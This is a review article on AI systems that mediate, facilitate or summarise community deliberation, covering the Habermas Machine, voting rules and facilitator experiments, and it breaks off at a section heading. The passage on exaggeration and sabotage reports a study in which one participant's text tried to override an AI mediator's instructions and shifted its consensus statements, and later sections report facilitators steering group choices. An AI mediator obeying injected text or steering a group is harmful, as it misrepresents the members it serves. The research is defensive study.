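# Protocols for partnership between AI systems and human communities: what has been proposed and what the tests show

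## What is a partnership protocol, and what would make its decisions aligned?

Governments, online platforms and AI companies have begun to use AI systems in the procedures that groups of people use to make decisions. For example, a town council that must decide what to do with its high street might put the question to residents on a website. Several thousand people write answers, an AI system condenses them into two pages, and the council reads the two pages and decides. Towns have practical reasons to try this. *Designing for Constructive Civic Communication* (Overney, 2025) describes officials who receive more comments than they can analyse and often reply late or not at all, and residents who feel their feedback goes "into a void".

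The residents are a community, which here means a group of people with a shared matter to decide. The users of an online platform or the public that an AI model affects can also be a community. The arrangement between residents, AI and council is a protocol, a fixed procedure that sets who contributes what, what the AI does with those contributions, and who makes the final decision.

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and may revise their views before deciding. The OECD, which has studied citizens' assemblies, distinguishes it from debate (where the aim is to win), bargaining (where people trade concessions), dialogue (which seeks understanding but no decision) and "opinion giving" (where people state their views without first learning about the issue or having to listen to anyone). By that standard, nobody in the town has deliberated yet, because the residents have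 only given opinions.

A collective decision is aligned if it matches the considered preferences of the people it binds, judged by a stated standard. The preferences need to be considered because views can change a great deal once people have thought about a question. In 2011 Japan's government was considering privatising the pension system. In a random sample of citizens, 69 per cent supported the idea before a long weekend of briefing and discussion, and 29 per cent did afterwards.

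The words "by a stated yardstick" are there because of an argument in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it. On this view, a poll, an assembly and an AI summary each produce a reasonable but different representation of what a public wants. If this is right, nobody can check the town's two pages against the town's true will, but people can run particular tests and say which ones they ran. The argument seems sound for groups, though an individual resident can still tell whether a summary has misreported her.

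### Five roles for the AI

The AI system can take one of five roles in a protocol, and each leaves different work with people.

A mediator collects members' written opinions and drafts a group statement (a text for the group to adopt as its shared position) for them to judge. In Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, the best-known example, members criticise the draft and approve or reject it. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) treat the system's texts as proposals and do not intend it to produce binding policy on its own.

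A facilitator guides a live discussion, for instance by sharing out speaking time, and has no vote. People supply the arguments and make the decision. Facilitation differs from mediation, where the participants may never talk to one another.

The town's AI is a summariser or drafter, which condenses contributions or helps to write proposals. People are formally responsible for everything else, including checking the summary against the originals. But few officials will reread several thousand comments, and Tessler and colleagues note that a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions is already hard for people to evaluate. The council is free to decide as it likes, but it bases its decision on whatever the two-page summary includes.

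An AI representative argues or votes on behalf of one particular person, who may be absent. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) holds that the input should still come from that person, who should be able to inspect and correct what the agent said in their name. This arrangement requires the least ongoing effort from people, but it also gives the AI the most room to misrepresent them unnoticed.

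Finally, the community may set the rules that an AI system follows. Members might, for example, contribute to a model constitution, a written set of principles that an AI model is trained to follow. How much control they keep depends on the company or government that runs the system. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, grade this from level 0, where the authority decides alone, to level 5:

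- At level 1 the public process informs the authority, which interprets the results as it wishes.
- At level 2 the process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand.
- At level 3 the authority has no veto, provided the decision is feasible and within the question set.
- At level 4 binding processes start automatically when some agreed condition arises, such as the release of a new model.
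- At level 5 the public system also controls when and how such processes run.

The scale works for towns as well. The council in the opening case is at level 1, however good its AI is.

*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) divides the field differently, into moderation, translation, facilitation, summarisation and writing assistance. These all help people who take part themselves, so the list doesn't cover an AI that votes for someone or an AI whose own rules are being decided. Many deliberation platforms still don't use AI. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) compared seven platforms and found no AI role in four of them.

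### Fishkin's trilemma and the use of lotteries

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that three democratic goals, mass participation, political equality and deliberation, are hard to achieve together. Institutions that achieve two of them tend to fall short on the third. A general election gives everyone an equal vote, but a voter with one vote among millions has little reason to study the issues. An open forum can be large and thoughtful, but the people who attend differ from those who don't. A citizens' assembly, in which ordinary residents study a question over several meetings and make recommendations, can achieve both equality and deliberation, but only among its members.

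Assemblies get their equality from random selection. Usually, the authority invites a very large number of people drawn by lot, then holds a second draw among those who volunteer to pick a group that matches the population on characteristics such as age, gender, place and income. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who reviewed such processes for the OECD, found this method in 59 per cent of cases. An open call tends to attract people who are older, male, well-educated, affluent, white and urban. A lottery reduces this problem more than other recruitment methods do, but does not remove it entirely, since people who ignore the invitation never enter the second draw. Such processes are also slow, taking an average of 3.7 full days of meetings over 6.6 weeks.

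The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that an assembly with real power would ask everyone else to defer blindly to conclusions they had no part in reaching and may disagree with. Fishkin replies that the deference need not be blind, because a well-run assembly can show the public the reasons that changed its members' minds. He also accepts that a small sample is second best. His fuller proposal, made with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, is a national holiday on which everyone receives a stipend to deliberate in small groups. That would require hundreds of thousands of groups, which is partly why Fishkin's colleagues at Stanford have built an automated moderator.

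The general case for AI is similar. Deliberation stays small largely because of the cost of the people who run it. No human mediator can combine a thousand written opinions, but a language model can at least produce a text from them. Tessler and colleagues sketch how this might work for 1,000 residents. The system would seek common ground at 100 virtual tables of ten people, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and then among the clusters, so that residents could inspect the statements at every stage. They call for tests of this proposal.

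This may only partly resolve the trilemma, for two reasons. First, Low and colleagues point out that an AI mediator saves the organiser time, but participants must still read, write and come back. Mass participation is therefore still limited by how much attention people will give, and this limit is the main argument for AI representatives. Second, equality can suffer if a model predicts some members' preferences less accurately, for instance because they write in non-standard English. Those members lose influence even though the procedure formally treats everyone alike.

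### How individual votes become one result

Most protocols eventually need an aggregation rule, a formula that turns many individual rankings or votes into one collective result. The choice of formula matters more than it may seem. Suppose three residents rank a library, a park and a bus route. The first ranks them library, park, bus; the second park, bus, library; and the third bus, library, park. Two of the three prefer the library to the park, two prefer the park to the bus, and two prefer the bus to the library, so whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another option.

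The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out conditions that sound modest. The rule should respect unanimous preferences, no single person should dictate the result, and the group's comparison of two options should depend only on how individuals compare those two. Except in the very simplest cases, no aggregation rule meets all the conditions. Someone has to choose which to give up, and in an AI mediator that choice is built into the software.

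A more practical fault of majority counting is that it can leave a minority with nothing. In *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020) imagine a town, Twotown, with 90,000 residents and $90,000 to spend on projects that cost $30,000 each. The 60,000 people on the left side all vote for three local projects, and the 30,000 on the right side all vote for a single project on their side. If the city funds the projects with the most votes, it will fund all three on the left. A third of the residents will get nothing, and this would happen every year if the voting pattern held. Some cities respond by holding a separate vote in each district, but that does not help groups such as cyclists or parents, who live all over town.

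Peters and colleagues propose a remedy, now known as the Method of Equal Shares, that gives each voter an equal part of the budget, in this case one dollar. A project wins when its supporters can jointly pay for it, and they split the cost as evenly as they can. Each person on the left spends 50 cents on each of two projects, which uses up their dollar. Each person on the right spends their whole dollar on one project. The people on the left therefore get two projects and those on the right get one, in proportion to their populations.

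The Swiss city of Aarau used this rule in 2023 to spend 50,000 francs. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that 1,703 people voted, each distributing ten points among at least three of 33 projects. The rule funded 17 projects, while the usual count would have funded seven projects that were more expensive, and every district received some of the money, as *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports. Pournaras adds that even voters who did not win found such methods fairer. Seven large projects might have done more good than 17 small ones, so funding more projects is not in itself a better use of the money. The Aarau vote does show that applying a different formula to the same ballots can change who gets something.

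### Six yardsticks

A town that wanted to know whether its decision was aligned could apply six tests.

1. Members' endorsement: do the members approve of the result when they see it? This is the easiest test to run, by vote or survey. It is also easy to satisfy with a text that offends nobody. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends that evaluations measure the quality of the deliberation instead of user satisfaction.
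2. Fidelity to what they said: does the output contain the views that people actually gave? *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which draws on 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, found that AI summaries tend to under-represent minority positions.
3. Equal influence: would a change in one member's input move the result as much as the same change in another's? An equal right to submit a comment does not guarantee this.
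4. Quality of the outcome, where somebody can measure it. A group that makes a forecast can be right or wrong. For many civic questions there is no answer key, and this test drops out.
5. Acceptance by those who lose. Political scientists speak of losers' consent, which Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, defines as whether participants who do not get their preferred outcome still accept it as fair.
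6. Whether anyone acts on the result. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė could find data on this for 55 deliberative processes, nearly all of them without AI. Authorities implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76 per cent of these cases and none in 11 per cent. The true record may well be worse, because authorities have less reason to document recommendations that they ignored.

The timing of a test also matters, because endorsement measured before any discussion records people's first impressions, and the Japanese pension result suggests how misleading those can be. Ovadya and colleagues would also want participants to be well informed, the process to withstand manipulation, and outsiders to be able to follow it. A procedure can meet all three conditions and still produce a result that fails one of the six tests.

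A decision can pass some of these tests and fail others, as an invented example shows. One hundred residents answer the question about the high street. Seventy want to close it to cars and 30 do not, and 20 of those 30 explain that they cannot walk far and need a lift to the pharmacy door. The AI drafts a statement: "We want a calmer high street, with changes that respect everyone." Eighty-eight residents approve it, and within a month the council closes the street to all cars. The decision passes on endorsement and action. It fails on fidelity because the statement omits the one specific request that 20 people made, and on equal influence because the AI would have written the same statement without their replies. When the council later asks those 20 whether the process was fair, four say it was.

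Suppose the AI had instead written, "Close the street from ten until four, except to people who cannot walk far." Only 74 approve, because some supporters dislike the exception and some opponents dislike the closure. The statement is faithful, and the 20 replies visibly changed it. Sixteen of the 20 call the process fair. But the council has no money for a permit scheme and shelves the plan, so this version fails on action. Nobody yet knows which policy was better, because that depends on accidents and shop takings over the following years. A council that looked only at approval would choose the first draft, 88 to 74. Tessler and colleagues raise the same worry about mediation in very large groups, where a system optimised for endorsement might produce short, bland statements with little content.

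## Can an AI mediator write a statement that a divided group endorses?

Most of the evidence on AI mediators comes from one system, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the system and experiments with 5,734 participants from the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, on their reading, held that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

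### How the Habermas Machine works

In a typical session, five people spend about an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never speak to one another. Each person deals privately with the machine, much as parties to a dispute might sit in separate rooms while a human mediator goes between them. For each question, the protocol has seven steps:

1. Each member takes five minutes to write an opinion, on average 65 words long, usually with reasons.
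2. A generative model, which is a language model with 70 billion parameters, takes in all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model, called the reward model, takes in one member's opinion at a time and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
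5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member writes a critique of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

DeepMind trained both models on data from earlier participants. The generative model learned from statements that participants had rated highly for quality, and the reward model learned from participants' rankings of statements. The reward model predicts a score for each statement for a given person, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that the person prefers the higher-scoring statement: 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 73 per cent when the gap is one.

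The simulated election therefore uses guesses about what members want. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) draws attention to the difference between inferring what people want and asking them. The machine does both, because members also vote at steps 5 and 7, but they only see statements that have already won a simulated election.

### A worked election

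The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares every statement with every other. Suppose that five residents of the town with the high street are considering three drafts:

- A: close the street to cars all day.
- B: close it from ten until four, except to people who cannot walk far.
- C: keep it open and slow the traffic down.

Suppose five residents rank three statements. Two rank them A, B, C, one ranks them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. B wins because three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C. If the software counted only first choices, B would come last with one vote.

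Sometimes the results form a cycle, as they did with the library, the park and the bus route. Suppose the two residents who favour A decide that a timed closure would be the worst option and rank the drafts A, C, B. B still beats A and A still beats C, each by three votes to two, but C now beats B by four to one.

The Schulze method then looks at chains of wins. A chain is only as strong as its weakest win, so if B beats A with three votes and A beats C with three, B has a chain to C with a strength of three. The method compares the strongest chain in each direction:

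| Direct win | Strength | Strongest chain the other way | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | 4 | B over A, A over C | 3 | C ranks above B |
| B over A | 3 | A over C, C over B | 3 | Tie |
| A over C | 3 | C over B, B over A | 3 | Tie |

B is eliminated because C ranks above it. Nothing ranks above A or C, so they tie, and the software needs another rule to choose between them.

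DeepMind chose this method because near-copies of a statement do not split the vote. A language model writes the 16 candidate statements, and several of them may mean almost the same thing. If only first choices were counted, two versions of a popular statement could divide its supporters and both lose.

### The 2022 predecessor

An earlier system used a different kind of rule. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a reward model to predict how strongly each member would agree with a candidate, then combined the scores u₁ to uₙ with this formula:

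W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how heavily the rule penalizes inequality. When α is zero, W is the plain average, which is the utilitarian rule. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the least satisfied member's score matters. This is the Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.

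Suppose five people would give one statement scores of 7, 7, 7, 6 and 1, and a second statement 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The averages are 5.6 and 4.8, so the utilitarian rule picks the first. The lowest scores are 1 and 4, so the Rawlsian rule picks the second.

Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the rules, either in average agreement or in the agreement of the least satisfied member, even though the choice of rule looks politically important. They suggest that the statements chosen by the utilitarian rule already reflected minority views. The 16 candidates may also have been so alike that any rule would have led to much the same text.

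In 41 per cent of the rounds that began with members on different sides, at least one of the 2022 system's statements won some degree of agreement from everyone.

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the system used the group's opinions or just wrote agreeable prose. For some statements, they silently left out one or two members' opinions. Those members agreed less with the result, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. This is good evidence that individual opinions affected the text.

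Averaging scores, however, assumes that one person's six means the same as another's, and it may reward people who overstate how much they like or dislike a statement. Tessler and colleagues make both points in their 2026 assessment of the Habermas Machine. Rankings avoid the first problem and reduce the second, because nobody can rank a statement lower than last.

### Did groups endorse the statements?

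DeepMind compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each group to mediate. It trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent.

This is a fairly modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The experiment also had no critique phase, so it compared single drafts rather than the whole protocol. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly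 or included the minority's view. The machine's larger advantage is probably speed, since it took seconds and people took several minutes.

Critiques improved the statements. Across three cohorts, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. People may favour a text simply because they have put more work into it, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine drafted some of the new statements without using them. Members preferred the statements that had used their critiques.

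Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to the Habermas Machine's high endorsement. They tested this by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see how much each contributes. The 2022 results differ slightly, in that choosing among 16 candidates raised agreement but training the generative model on good examples raised it more. Either way, a council that pastes residents' comments into a chatbot and asks for a consensus has not reproduced the Habermas Machine. DeepMind found that its small, specially trained system did better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, and current models may have narrowed or closed the gap.

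### Did the groups become less divided?

Before and after each session, members said whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". The researchers scored each group by the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. After deliberation with the machine, the score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one such move in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

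Reading other people's opinions does not seem to explain this convergence. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without receiving a group statement, and their groups did not become less divided. The effect may not depend on AI either, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds that human mediators won. It may come from mediation through a shared text, and *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) found no significant gain in consensus when AI facilitators joined live discussions.

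Participants reported no change in their view in 60 per cent of rounds and a move closer to the group's view in 30 per cent.

### What happened to minorities?

A statement could win high approval by giving the majority what it wants. To test for this, the researchers converted each opinion and statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured where it fell on a line between "yes" and "no". They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group statement.

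Minorities made up 29 per cent of the members on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, almost exactly their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. A likely explanation is that the first draft leaned towards the majority, minority members objected, and the machine used their objections in the revision.

This is encouraging, but the measure is coarse. It can detect that a statement about the high street moved towards "no", but not that the statement had dropped the 20 residents' request for a lift to the pharmacy door. Opinion also moved towards the majority more often (in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds) than towards the minority (in 20 to 26 per cent).

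### The representative sample

Most participants in the other experiments came from an online recruitment platform, so DeepMind also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries to choose assembly members, selected them to match the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They considered nine questions over three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Endorsement was about as high as in the other experiments, and division fell again.

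Opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The evidence was weaker for the other three shifts, which were in favour of a higher minimum wage, net zero emissions and encouraging national pride, and views on Brexit did not change.

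These shifts could come from people learning from one another or from steering, which is a change in a group's decision that comes from the AI and not from the members' own reasons. The researchers checked whether groups moved more when the machine's statements leaned further towards "agree" than the group's middle opinion did. They found no significant relationship, but the estimate pointed in that direction, so modest steering remains possible. A stronger test would give the same questions to similar groups without the machine.

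The experiments are good evidence that the machine can write statements that small groups endorse. The team registered its sample sizes and main analyses in advance and published its data. But DeepMind tested its own system, on people in one country, with data from January to August 2023. An independent repeat with new participants would be valuable, particularly if they had a real decision to make.

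### Is agreement the right target?

Some critics think the machine succeeds at the wrong task. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how morally inclusive it is. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the designers misread Habermas. For Habermas, people who deliberate must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their position. This does not mean that a discussion should end in agreement, and in recent work Habermas calls consensus "unattainable". A good deliberation might show that two positions are irreconcilable.

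Tessler and colleagues reply that "common ground" is looser than consensus. It covers anything members accept for the purposes of the conversation, including a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Such a statement could set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation.

This reply is convincing about what a similar machine could do, but the machine in the experiments chose drafts by predicting which ones members would agree with. Nothing in that process specifically rewards an accurate account of a disagreement. Still, the machine does not force people to agree, and the critics go too far if they mean that it does. It always returns a statement, but members can rate it poorly, and most groups in the first cohort still had people on both sides or undecided at the end.

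Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) make a related objection in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*. They say that participants do not deliberate at all, because they never argue with one another and the machine instead calculates what they will find acceptable. Participants do more than answer a poll, since they give reasons and respond to a text that draws on other people's reasons, but they cannot question the person who holds the opposing view. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may lose the trust and empathy that people build face to face, but say that people may speak more honestly when nobody is there to judge them. DeepMind's experiments cannot settle which effect is larger, because none of them included a group whose members talked to one another.

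### Political choices in the design

Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine is less neutral than it appears. The designers wrote a set of sample questions, a language model produced thousands more in the same style, and the designers removed any they thought might provoke offensive or extreme comments. One sample question was whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, a phrase that may imply that taxes have already gone up a lot. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that this criticism applies more to the experiments than to the machine, since a town could supply its own questions.

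The objection to the voting rule is harder to dismiss. Palomo Hernández describes the machine's idea of fairness as utilitarian, which fits the 2022 system better than the later one, but participants did not choose the later system's Schulze method either. Tessler and colleagues present the explicit rule as an advantage because anyone can inspect it and a community could replace it with one that gives minorities more weight. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) pursues a version of this idea, using search methods designed to help the least satisfied member. It draws on opinions from the Habermas Machine's dataset, but a language model estimates how well each statement fits each person, so the results do not show that real members would be happier.

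An explicit rule is better than a hidden one, but someone still has to decide who sets it. The 2022 null result also suggests that changing the rule may achieve little if the candidate statements are all similar. Tessler and colleagues note that DeepMind prevented exact duplicates but took no other special steps to make the candidates diverse.

Members also need a way to challenge the text. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the machine's predictions of their rankings so that they can correct any errors. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes linking each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. The software would remove a contribution, regenerate the clause and check whether it changed. Members could then challenge any clause that misrepresented them. Zaghouani offers this as a blueprint for testing. It would address the pharmacy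 problem more directly than a score between "yes" and "no".

### The machine does not inform anyone

The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so if the members are badly informed, its statement may be too. Even the virtual assembly left out the expert evidence that citizens' assemblies normally hear. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to find considered preferences. The Japanese citizens who turned against pension privatisation had briefings as well as discussion. In an hour with the Habermas Machine, participants learn only what four other people believe or know first-hand, and only through a draft statement.

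DeepMind's researchers deliberately left information out so they could study how to combine opinions fairly, and they say any real use should be part of a larger process. In their 2026 assessment, they suggest that an AI system could answer members' questions from a balanced set of sources agreed in advance, or help members check one another's claims. They also warn that an assistant that selects the facts could lead people towards a particular conclusion, and that the risk of manipulation grows if it builds rapport with them one to one. Adding information could therefore help members form better-considered preferences, but it could also make it harder to detect when they are being steered.

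### Exaggeration and sabotage

The machine relies on people to write what they really think, and the high-street example shows why they might not. If everyone is sincere, B wins, and the two residents who favour A get their second choice. If those two instead write that a timed closure would be intolerable, the reward model will probably rank B last for them. That produces the circle described above, in which B drops out and A and C tie. If the software breaks ties at random, the two residents have given up a certain second choice for an even chance of getting their favourite or their least favourite.

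Manipulating the result would be difficult in a single session, because members write their first opinions without seeing anyone else's. It would become easier at the critique stage, when they have seen what the group is likely to accept. Tessler and colleagues expect that some people could learn to do it by using the machine repeatedly, and they call for researchers to test this by deliberately attacking the system.

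Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested whether one participant could manipulate simpler AI mediators. The study took opinions from DeepMind's 2023 data and replaced one in each group with text that tried to override the model's instructions. Seven small, widely available models then wrote consensus statements. They were most vulnerable when opinion was evenly balanced, which is when a group most needs a fair mediator. For one of the models, attacks changed the statement's position 58 per cent of the time. Filtering, structured summaries and extra training together cut this to 20 per cent, but the defended model also took a different position from the original in about 15 per cent of cases without an attack.

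These models wrote a single statement with no simulated election, and no people voted on the result, so the figures do not apply directly to the Habermas Machine. People using it could notice a hijacked draft and vote it down. They would be less likely to notice that another participant had exaggerated. The participants in DeepMind's experiments had little reason to exaggerate, since no policy depended on what they wrote.

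## Does an AI facilitator help people who are talking to each other?

An AI facilitator, unlike the Habermas Machine, joins a live conversation. It might summarise the discussion, invite a quiet member to speak or ask someone for a reason. Experiments suggest that AI facilitators can help group members share what they know, but there is much less evidence that facilitators help people with different priorities agree.

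### The charity experiments

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, researchers at Google DeepMind asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide money among charities. In each of three rounds, the members saw three charities from a list of nine, privately wrote down how they would split a budget, discussed it by text for up to five minutes, and then privately wrote down a second split. The researchers then donated $7,200 according to the groups' answers, giving more weight to the groups that agreed most.

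The first study, with 68 groups, compared three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini) that had the same short instruction to help the group reach consensus. The second, with 225 groups, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies with having no facilitator. A summarising facilitator restated people's views and pointed out where they overlapped. A principles-based facilitator watched for six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and was supposed to speak only when it found one. The researchers told both to stay neutral and add no ideas of their own. Every group went through all three conditions in random order.

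The researchers measured consensus before and after each discussion with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between two members' figures for the same charity. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two of the nine figures the group wrote down. If the members agree completely, Dₒ is zero and alpha is one. The researchers converted alpha to a score out of 100 with the formula (300α + 100)/4.

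Suppose three members split the money 60/20/20, 40/40/20 and 40/20/40. Dₒ is 267 and Dₑ is 400, so alpha is 0.33 and the score is 50. The groups in the second study started at about that score. If two of the members then settle on 50/30/20 and the third on 40/40/20, the score rises to 89.

The measure can give a low score to people who nearly agree. Three people who choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 score zero because they differ as much over each charity as the charities differ from one another. This probably doesn't explain the results, since a simpler measure of the distance between members' splits also showed only small differences between conditions.

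The second study's averages were as follows:

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in members' messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

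Consensus rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the principles-based one. These differences were not statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect fairly small effects, so a big benefit in this setting is unlikely. But there was little room for improvement, because at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in perfect agreement. Members had a reason to agree because agreement gave their group more influence over the donations.

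### Did the facilitators steer the groups?

The facilitators did change what some groups decided. Average allocations to the Global Fund for Women were 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The consensus score does not measure this shift, because a group can agree just as strongly on a different split.

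From reading the transcripts, the researchers suspect that facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent by restating them. In one discussion from the first study, a member wanted to give 40 per cent to each of two animal charities and 20 per cent to an orphans' charity. Another had chosen 50/50/0 but was happy to change. Gemini restated both positions and later asked whether the group would accept 50/50/0 or whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans. All three members accepted 50/50/0 within about half a minute. But the first member had already offered to move to 50/50, so the group might have chosen that split anyway.

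This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the women's charity losing money rather than gaining it. The researchers also describe the analysis as exploratory, because they designed the study to detect changes in consensus, not in allocations to particular charities.

The shift also may not count as steering in the full sense, which requires that the change did not come from the members' own reasons. The random order of the conditions is good evidence that the facilitators caused the shift. But the principles-based facilitator often asked people to explain their choices, and some may have changed their minds because they thought harder about the question. To find out, the researchers would need to know why people changed their minds and whether they stood by the change later.

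### Feeling included and being included

Participants in the second study preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. People who preferred the summarising facilitator gave this reason in 90 explanations, and those who preferred the principles-based one gave it in 106. The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion" because participation was no more equal with a facilitator, even though the principles-based one tried to draw in quiet members 251 times.

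The evidence for the illusion is weaker than the name suggests. People praised the facilitators' inclusiveness when they explained their preferences at the end, but in ratings after each round they reported feeling no more heard with a facilitator than without one. Counting messages is also a crude way to measure participation, since a brief agreement counts as much as a new argument. A better measure would check whether other members took up what a quiet person said. Still, an organiser who relied on participants' comments would have concluded that the facilitator made participation fairer, but none of the researchers' measurements supported that.

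Facilitators can also take up a lot of the conversation. In the first study, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116.

All of these results come from five-minute chats between strangers who had the same information and little to disagree about. The models were small, fast, and run without extended reasoning, and more capable ones are now available. The experiments also had no human facilitator, so they can't show whether a skilled person would have done better.

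### Sharing what members know

A facilitator may help more when group members hold different information. Psychologists study this with hidden profile tasks, in which each member receives only some of the facts and the best option looks worse than it is until the group combines those facts. These tasks have a correct answer, so researchers can judge the quality of the decision directly.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event (*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 2025). Each group had either no help, a single message encouraging members to share information, a human facilitator or GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact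 in 61 per cent of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 47 per cent of those with a human facilitator and 39 per cent of those with no help.

The gain in participation may have come from addressing people by name. 68 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were addressed to a particular member, compared with 25 per cent of the human facilitators' messages. But the groups did not make better decisions. They chose the best city 23 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, 30 per cent with a human and 31 per cent with no facilitator, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

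A newer experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), had a better result. In it, 138 groups of three people tried to choose the best of three job candidates. In some groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. GPT-5 was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 per cent of the groups with GPT-5 and 32.6 per cent of those without.

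Several things could explain the difference. In the Microsoft task, everyone's information favoured the same wrong city, so groups began with a mistaken consensus. In the hiring task, each member's information favoured a different candidate, which gave them a reason to keep talking. The hiring facilitator also used a newer model, could play devil's advocate and spoke only when it judged that an intervention would help, while Microsoft's posted every 90 seconds. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, nobody can yet say which differences mattered.

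The improvement may also partly reflect more unanimous voting. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of them may have won over a lone dissenter where an unfacilitated group would have split two to one. Winning over dissenters is useful if the majority is right, but it would be worrying on a question with no correct answer.

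They also tested whether the facilitator should address the whole group or message each member privately. The two versions did equally well, but participants preferred the shared one, and some disliked the idea that the AI was telling each person something different. This seems like a good reason to make facilitation public by default, since members can only object to steering they can see.

### A moderator that mostly keeps order

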